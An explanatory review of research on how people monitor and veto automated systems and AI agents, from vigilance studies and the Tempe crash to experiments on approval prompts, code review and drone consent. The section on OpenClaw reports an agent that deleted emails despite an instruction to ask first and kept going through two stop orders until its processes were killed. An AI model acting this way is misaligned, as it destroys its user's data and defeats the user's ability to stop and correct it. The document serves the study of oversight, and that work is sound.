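Someone who watches an agent between alarms will see harmless actions nearly all the time. They might miss a harmful action because their attention has faded over a long watch, because they have seen so few harmful actions that they no longer search properly, or because they trust the agent too much to check it. These causes are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A rest break may restore the person's attention without reducing their trust in the agent.

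### Long watches and rare targets

In the classic study of long watches, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and a little over a quarter in later half hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of it came early, and people still caught most of the jumps at the end.

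A decline like this can occur because people become worse at telling a signal from the background, or because they see it as well as before but respond less readily. Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that people become worse at telling signals from the background only if the task loads their memory and events come quickly. Otherwise, they only respond less readily. Watching a coding agent can easily meet both conditions, since the supervisor has to compare a fast stream of commands with instructions the user gave an hour ago.

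Approval prompts protect against some lapses of attention, because the agent waits if the supervisor's mind wanders. But the supervisor may still judge prompts less well after two hours of answering them than at the start.

Prompts offer no such protection when people miss harmful actions because those actions are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. The experiment resembles approval more closely than monitoring, because people had to answer yes or no for every image.

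Yan's participants, who saw many unwanted actions, stopped a far larger share than Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command. Rarity probably explains some of this difference but is unlikely to explain most of it. In the image search, making targets fifty times rarer lowered the catch rate by 23 percentage points, from 93% to 70%, while the two agent experiments differ by 46 points.

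People miss some rare targets in visual searches because they respond too hastily. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer and found that rarity then had little effect on how often they missed targets. Wolfe's group later found that, with harder images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A short delay after a supervisor clicks "approve" might therefore allow them to correct some hasty approvals, but it won't help if they never recognised the harm.

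### The 1993 flight simulator experiments

Complacency is harder to isolate, because a complacent person and a tired one may miss the same event. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main task, participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. They completed four 30-minute sessions.

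The routine's reliability differed between groups. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) gives the two levels as 87.5% and 56.25%, or 14 and 9 out of every 16 malfunctions.

| Reliability of the routine | Malfunctions left to the person, out of 16 | How well people caught them |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly high | 2 | Poorly |
| Constantly low | 7 | About as poorly |
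| Switching between high and low every 10 minutes | 2 or 7 | Much better |

When the routine's reliability was constant, people caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four fifths when its reliability changed. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes.

The length of the watch can't explain this result, because all the groups worked for the same time. Rare malfunctions can't explain it either, because the group with constantly low reliability had more of them to catch than the group with changing reliability, yet did worse. People seem to decide early how closely to check a machine and to reconsider only if its behaviour changes. Prinzel links this to the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who accept something uncritically at first keep accepting it uncritically, even once it matters.

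The result is about automation with constant reliability, though it is often described as a warning about automation with high reliability. People monitored a routine that missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions as badly as they monitored the better one. A supervisor might also become inattentive when an agent has a constant and fairly high error rate.

When people only had to monitor the system, they caught the malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is encouraging for a firm that can pay someone only to watch an agent, but less so for a programmer doing other work at the same time. Even the more reliable routine, though, missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas someone watching a good agent may wait days for its first harmful action. The experiment cannot show whether a person with no other task would still be alert by then.

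### Workload, expertise and later studies

An earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), which Prinzel describes, also supports the idea that competing tasks matter. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours with an automated aid that failed once early and once late. They responded faster to the second failure, the opposite of what we would expect if they were growing complacent. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was because the participants had only one task and a fairly short session.

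Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison between constant and changing reliability in 1997 and got a similar result. They also moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this did not prevent poor monitoring. Putting an agent's activity log in the middle of the supervisor's screen may therefore improve monitoring less than a firm expects. The replication was not independent, because all three researchers had worked on the original study.

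In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that automation bias affects teams and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Firms are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by choosing experienced supervisors or telling them to be careful.

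The review also distinguishes omission errors, where people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, from commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice. A complacent supervisor makes omission errors when monitoring, by letting harmful actions run, and commission errors when asked for approval, by agreeing to harmful proposals. Complacency differs from habituation because a striking new prompt design may get a trusting supervisor to look at the prompt without making them doubt the agent.

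Prinzel found that people who were confident in their own monitoring were less prone to complacency, but they made less use of automation to manage their workload and were more prone to other lapses. Selecting confident supervisors could therefore reduce complacency but increase other lapses.

The largest doubts are about how far laboratory results apply to skilled work. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but left people worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off among operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators. Trained crews with good displays may therefore cope better than the laboratory studies suggest, but most people who use coding agents have had no comparable training in supervision.

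### When looking away is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. Someone watching several things has to look away from each of them most of the time, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. A missed failure shows complacency only if the person checked the display less often than the best strategy required. To call them complacent without knowing this is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", Moray and Inagaki wrote in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance.

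A simple calculation shows what "less often than the best strategy required" could mean. Suppose the signs of a failure are visible for *T* seconds, during which the supervisor can still stop the harm, and that the supervisor glances at the screen every *i* seconds. If *i* is at least *T*, they catch a share *T*/*i* of the failures. Let each glance cost *k* seconds of work and each missed failure cost *L* seconds, and let *m* be the average number of failures per second. The average cost per second is then

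*k*/*i* + *mL*(1 − *T*/*i*) = *mL* + (*k* − *mLT*)/*i*.

The first term on the left is the time spent looking, and the second is the expected loss from missed failures. If *mLT* is greater than *k*, the supervisor should look as often as is useful, once every *T* seconds. If it is smaller, they should not look at all. In this simple model, looking only occasionally is never the best choice unless *mLT* equals *k*.

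Suppose the veto window is ten seconds, a glance takes one second, and a missed failure destroys eight hours of work. Looking every ten seconds saves more time than it takes if the agent fails more than once in 80 hours. A programmer who ignores an agent that fails once in 200 hours will miss the failure but may still have made the right choice. If the failure could waste 500 hours of a customer's time, the programmer would do better to look every ten seconds.

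In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson applied a more detailed model to data from earlier experiments. In their model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. People using automation with constant, high reliability divided their attention less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they improved with time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as trust builds. Their argument weakens the usual explanation of the early results more than it improves the outlook for supervision, because these people still monitored inefficiently overall.

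A fair test of complacency therefore has to record where people look and when, usually with an eye tracker. To work out how often people should have looked, the experimenters must also know how often the machine fails, how long each failure stays visible, what participants have been told about its reliability, and how much their other tasks are worth compared with a missed failure. Eye tracking also separates people who did not look from people who looked at the failure but did not recognise it. In the formula for monitoring, not looking lowers *w* and not recognising the failure lowers *q*.

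The corresponding record for approval prompts would show how long the person spent on each part. A supervisor who approves a harmful command after half a second probably did not read it, while one who studies it for a minute before approving it may need a clearer prompt or more knowledge of what the command does.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that monitoring failures come from the job as much as from the person doing it. Her examples are mainly from industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining work usually includes noticing when the automation fails and taking over.

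She next argues that people can't keep watch for problems themselves. She cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, but someone has to notice if the alarm fails, and the operator won't check it closely once it has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

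Bainbridge then argues that even an attentive operator cannot properly check the computer's decisions. The firm installed the computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can. The operator can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why anyone should trust that judgment if human judgment was not good enough for the job.

Taking over is difficult too. Manual skills and knowledge fade when people rarely use them. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and probably needs more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong. She concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone already controlling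 the process could do, and that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument is persuasive about people who must take control, but parts of it are too strong for a supervisor with a veto. Mackworth's participants still caught nearly three quarters of the signals after the first half hour, a serious decline but one that leaves monitoring far from impossible. Checking an action can also be much easier than performing it. A manager who cannot write code can still see that an agent should not email the salary list to a supplier. A supervisor with a veto also only has to stop the agent, and Bainbridge herself treats processes that can be shut down simply and cheaply as the easy case. Many agent tasks are like this, although there are exceptions such as a half-finished database transfer.

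Other parts of Bainbridge's analysis apply to AI agents almost unchanged. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, and a coding agent can hide one in the same way by working around error after error. Bainbridge also wrote that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them in a way and at a speed that people can follow. When failures develop within seconds and without warning, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do, and that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. An agent that can make instant payments without approval comes close to this case.

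Per-action approval removes the time pressure in Bainbridge's argument, but most of her argument still applies. A supervisor who can spend ten minutes on an approval prompt may still lack the skill to judge a program written by an agent that codes better than they do.

A later review, *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It used case studies to find where they persisted, which can show that the problems still occur but not how common they are.

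### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which makes this a case of monitoring with veto. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

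| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but takes her for a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but holds back for one second so that the operator can take over |
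| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to brake, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, a failure of *w* in the monitoring formula, and by the time she looked up the veto window had closed. The alert came far too late to help.

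She had looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. That figure alone might suggest a *w* of up to 66%, but an average shows little about how long each lapse lasts. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and 16 of those glances took less than three seconds. A pedestrian who appeared during one of the shorter glances might well have survived. She could therefore have had the same habit on many earlier drives without a serious accident, and Uber had given her an award for her overall performance a few months before.

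The crash meets Moray and Inagaki's test because a camera recorded where the operator was looking. With a window of two to four seconds and a life at stake, it is not sensible to look away for even five seconds, and the camera recorded her looking away for 26.5 seconds earlier in the trip. The length of her watch is a poor explanation for this, since she was already looking away during the first lap of the route. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue.

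The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency towards automation. That is plausible, as she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she had put the phone in place before setting off, and boredom or disregard for the rules could have led to the same behaviour. We can't tell from a single crash which of these was the cause. The NTSB also wrote that people become more complacent as automation improves, which fits this case better than it fits the 1993 experiment.

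Uber had made the operator's failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its test vehicles, leaving one person to watch the road and record events on a tablet. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera inside the car. Uber's system also switched off the car's original emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

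When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put two operators in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor if the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. This should raise *w*, although a camera that tracks only gaze won't detect an operator who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

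## How well people monitor AI agents

Evidence on how people monitor AI agents is newer and more limited than evidence from cockpits and control rooms. Most of it comes from programmers, who can let a coding agent run and interrupt it at any time.

### More freedom and more interruptions

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

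Anthropic thinks that people change their strategy as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the extra interruptions would be a sign of active monitoring.

But interruptions could also rise without anyone watching more closely. Someone who gets prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has turned them off has to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns with prompts and 21% of turns without them, regardless of experience. If the share of turns without prompts rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though people check fewer actions in advance and watch no more carefully than before.

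The reasons users interrupt don't show how well they monitor agents either. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user was adding technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have stopped harmful actions, but a user who comes back from lunch and stops a stuck agent also counts as interrupting, even though they weren't monitoring it while they were away.

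Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who dislike working with an agent probably give up sooner. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or staff may have paid less attention to it. Like the approval percentage, an interruption rate is a poor measure of the quality of supervision unless someone knows which actions were harmful.

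### When developers watch

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. A long run might reveal an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, but it wouldn't reveal a harmful action that takes only a second, such as copying a password file.

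These developers still supervised the agent. They restricted it in advance, planned work with it and reviewed its code afterwards, one of them line by line. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers also split work into such small tasks that there was little to watch. Reviewing afterwards is sensible for code that a developer can still reject, but it doesn't help with an email the agent has already sent.

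The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the explanation may fit less well now. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A quick glance covers a much smaller share of a longer run. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the developers' habits may not be typical.

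Developers also had trouble correcting an agent halfway through a task. One said that giving the agent the right context doesn't get it back on track, so the only thing that works is to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An early veto therefore throws away work, which gives people a reason to let a run finish even when they have doubts about it.

### Hidden defects in finished code

People who check an agent's work may still miss errors in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect.

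In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. The researchers had told participants that the automatic check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read, run and edit the code or question the agent, and they decided when the code was finished.

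The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with hidden defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). The other 43 attempts failed at different points:

| What the participant did | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
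| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most people who missed the defect did check, but often in ways that could not have exposed it, such as asking the agent whether its own code was correct.

A supervisor with a veto only has to recognise a problem, so the four people who found the defect but failed to fix it should count as successes here. That brings recognition to 32 of 71, or 45%.

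Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a firm can't find weak reviews by asking supervisors how sure they are. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

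Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how they had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Such feedback is harder to get at work, where a hidden defect may not surface for months. The agent's code was also faulty in four of every six tasks, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than they would with a good agent.

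### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

The order of the tasks seemed to matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between. Perhaps a failure makes people suspicious and a single success is enough to reassure them. If so, complacency would return quickly with an agent that works well most of the time.

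The samples are too small to rely on. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from six, so one more success in the smaller group would have doubled its rate. Some defects were also much easier to find than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. The gap between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for these differences in difficulty.

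Participants fixed close to 40% of hidden defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the same set of three tasks. This is another reason to doubt that a visible failure makes people more careful, since they should then catch more defects soon after one. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second set. The 50% is not far above 40%, so the surprising number is the 9%, which comes from six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

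Participants reviewed finished code, which could not yet hurt anyone, rather than monitoring a live agent, and the experiment required them to look at it. Someone watching a running agent has less time and may not be looking at all. On the other hand, an agent that deletes a customer database should be easier to catch than one that fails to subtract refunds.

### Clearer displays of an agent's steps

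If people miss errors because an agent's log is long and tedious, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps as text and screenshots.

The first study used the ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

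Next, the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were tested on different tasks, so the size of the gap means little. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a flowchart mainly shows the plan.

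The final study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the reported averages.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
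| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people caught the same number of errors, slightly faster. They were slightly more accurate only because they raised two fewer false alarms. They were also more confident in their answer when they missed an error. With so few people, any of these differences could be due to chance, but the results give little reason to expect a clearer log to help people catch more errors.

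Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in the display contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Ticks based on an independent check might work better, but the researchers did not test them.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

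One experiment came closer to live monitoring, because people watched recordings of an agent and could object along the way. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. One site had a box already ticked that consented to sharing personal data. Without knowing what the study was about, each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

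Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising an agent. The rate was higher with supervision on ten sites, lower on two, and 100% in both conditions on the other four. The largest gain was for the ticked box, from 33% to 80%. Each percentage comes from about 11 people.

Much of the improvement came from ending tasks early. Participants often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They avoided the dark pattern this way, sometimes without noticing it. This is a good way to use a veto, but the experiment can't show how often people would stop harmless tasks unnecessarily. All 16 sites were manipulative, so stopping was never a false alarm, and a participant who skipped every recording immediately would have scored 100%.

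Operator's own caution may explain some of the rest. When Tang and colleagues tested it earlier without a supervisor, it avoided the dark pattern on 11 sites and paused to ask the user for confirmation on the other five. The comparison between people working alone and people supervising Operator therefore mixes the effect of supervision with the effect of the agent's caution. On the five sites where Operator had asked for confirmation, supervisors avoided the dark pattern only 54% of the time on average. The result also depended most on the person at those sites, and a pause for confirmation is closer to an approval prompt than to a veto.

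Supervising also seemed to narrow people's attention to what the agent was doing. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks when supervising and 59% when working alone. That difference could easily be chance, but the interviews support it. Some participants looked only at the product the agent had picked, or only at the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

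This could matter a lot for overreach, which people often recognise by comparing an action with the alternatives. An agent that buys from the more expensive vendor looks fine to a supervisor who follows it to the checkout without seeing the cheaper option.

The screen layout also made monitoring harder. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, and while they were doing that, they weren't examining the website.

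### An agent that kept deleting email

A person who notices that an agent is causing harm still has to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how she failed to do this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, Yue asked the agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it by instant message. It kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about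 ‘accountability laundering’*.

Accounts of the damage differ, although they all go back to Yue's posts. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* said it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

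Yue had meant to supervise by approval. But her instruction to ask first was a sentence in the conversation, and she said the agent lost it during compaction, when an agent condenses the record of a long session to make room for more. The same arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. She called this a "rookie mistake", but it is easy to make because nothing tells the user that the agent has dropped an instruction. She ended up with monitoring and a veto without choosing them. A permission check in separate software would not have depended on the agent's memory.

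The veto failed for a similar reason. Yue was watching and saw at once that something was wrong, but her order to stop was a message that the agent had to read and obey. The problem was therefore *s* in the veto formula, rather than *w* or *q*. It is unclear whether the agent read her messages and carried on or was too busy to read them. Shutting down its processes worked because that did not require the agent to obey her.

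A delay in stopping an agent can do a lot of damage even when the supervisor reacts instantly. If an agent deletes three emails a second, a supervisor who needs a minute to reach the computer will lose 180 emails. A stop button on their phone that works within two seconds would limit the loss to six.

This is one incident, so it can't show how often vetoes fail this way. But it reveals a problem that the experiments could not have detected, because the recordings always stopped when Tang's participants paused them.

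### Watching, recognising and stopping

Each of these sources covers only part of the veto formula: watching (*w*), recognising the harm (*q*) or stopping it in time (*s*).

| Source | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None separately | Users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, for any reason |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | *w*, from interviews | Developers rarely watch a running agent |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | *q*, for finished code | 45% of hidden defects recognised |
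| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | *q*, for finished answers | 54% of wrong answers recognised |
| Tang and colleagues | *w* and *q* together, mixed with the agent's own caution | 85% of dark patterns avoided |
| Yue's account | *s*, in one case | Two stop orders failed, and shutting down the processes worked |

The figures for *q* are the most reliable, and they are not encouraging. People whose only job was to check finished work missed about half the errors. People monitoring an agent might do better at spotting more obvious harms, but they would also have less time.

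*w* is much less certain. The interviews suggest it is low in ordinary work, but none of these studies recorded how often people look at a running agent, or whether they look when it matters.

None of the studies measured *s*. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, which would leave supervisors plenty of time in most cases. But harmful actions are probably irreversible more often than the average action. To measure *s*, researchers would have to let people supervise a running agent whose harmful actions take effect after a known delay, and count how many of those actions the supervisors stop in time.

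## Approval and veto compared in cockpits, air traffic control and drone control

The experiments with AI agents tested either approval or monitoring, never both on the same actions. Aviation researchers have come closer to comparing the two directly. They call approval "management by consent" and monitoring with veto "management by exception".

Before the experiment described in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) surveyed 206 airline pilots. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only with their approval, and most often gave control as their main reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless they veto it, under time pressure, under a high workload and for less critical tasks. In 2026, many companies similarly proposed letting AI agents take minor actions without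 approval. Relying on a veto when busy is riskier than doing so for minor tasks, because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

In a survey of pilots, 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point. Presumably, many had misjudged what a system would do once they set it going. Substantial numbers also found automation too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both. The survey can't show whether approval or veto is safer.

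### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

In the experiment, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while answering a series of clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. The aircraft's computers proposed how to carry out a clearance, and the pilot could allow or refuse the proposal. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, describe two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong, for instance because it tells the crew to descend to an altitude above their current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way.

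The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they let the action go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular readings to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, rather than scan all their instruments. Suppose a controller moves a landing to a parallel runway and the pilot enters the change. Some flight computers then delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach, on the assumption that a new runway needs a new descent. The pilot sees the new runway on the display and has no reason to look for the missing restrictions, but the controller still expects the aircraft to obey them.

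Overreach by an AI agent can escape notice in the same way. A programmer who asks an agent to push the date fix will check that the fix has arrived. If the agent also loosened the repository's access settings, that check will still pass. An approval prompt that lists only the requested change would make this worse, and Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the automation as well as the pilots' trouble in predicting it. But putting the information on the screen may not be enough. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that showed an error still missed it among the clutter of similar numbers.

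Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense, since a pilot who trusts whoever sent an instruction has less reason to question it. The second is surprising, because complacency would produce the opposite. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less, know it less well and so can't tell when it departs from its normal behaviour. Whatever the reason, telling supervisors to be more suspicious of an agent may not make them better at catching its mistakes.

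Making consent easier also made some errors harder to notice. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which some pilots had a system that loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically. These pilots were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the new altitude by hand gives a pilot a chance to compare it with the current one, and loading it with a single button removes that chance. Most approval prompts for AI agents are closer to the single button than to manual entry.

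The experiment shows that an approval step can fail even with attentive professionals if they don't know what to look for. All 30 pilots worked by consent, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more with a veto.

### Two drone experiments that disagree

In 2002, Ruff and colleagues directly compared manual control, consent and exception by having one operator search for targets with up to four simulated drones at a time. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) summarises the result as a clear advantage for consent over both alternatives. But according to Cummings and Mitchell, Ruff's group found no difference in a 2004 follow-up.

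What changed between the two experiments matters a great deal, but the later literature doesn't make it clear. Cummings and Mitchell (2006) report both results without explaining why they differ. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites the two experiments together as evidence that consent is superior, although Cummings and Mitchell are two of its four authors. The 2006 account is easier to believe because it reports each experiment separately. On that reading, consent did better than veto in one experiment and equally well in the other, which is weak support for approval.

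Cummings and Mitchell also object that both experiments used the same level of automation for flying the drones, choosing their routes and managing the mission, so any benefit from consent might have been limited to one of these jobs. An experiment on AI agents that used one mode for everything from reading files to making payments would have the same flaw.

Consent might help because people who have to agree to each step keep up with what is going on. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, summarizing Ruff's work, report that consent came with the highest ratings for awareness of the situation and the most trust. They add that consent could overload an operator controlling many drones, because every decision has to pass through one person.

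That benefit also depends on the operator still thinking about each request. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which the computer proposed plans for armed drones and the operator could accept them, reject them or submit an alternative. The proposals were usually right, and operators got used to "automatically accepting" them, which looks like approval fatigue. As a result, the drones destroyed more things that were not targets.

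### Thirty seconds to stop a drone from firing

Cummings and Mitchell divided 12 people into four groups of three, each with a different version of their simulator for supervising four armed drones. Everyone completed an easier and a harder half-hour session with 19 targets to destroy. The easier session had seven unexpected events, such as new threats, and the harder one had 13.

| Version | Help from the computer | Who armed and fired | Wrong targets struck |
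|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Schedule as a table of text | The operator | More |
| Passive | Schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator | Fewer |
| Active | Timeline, plus warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | The operator | Fewer |
| Super-active | Timeline | The computer, unless the operator vetoed within up to 30 seconds | More |

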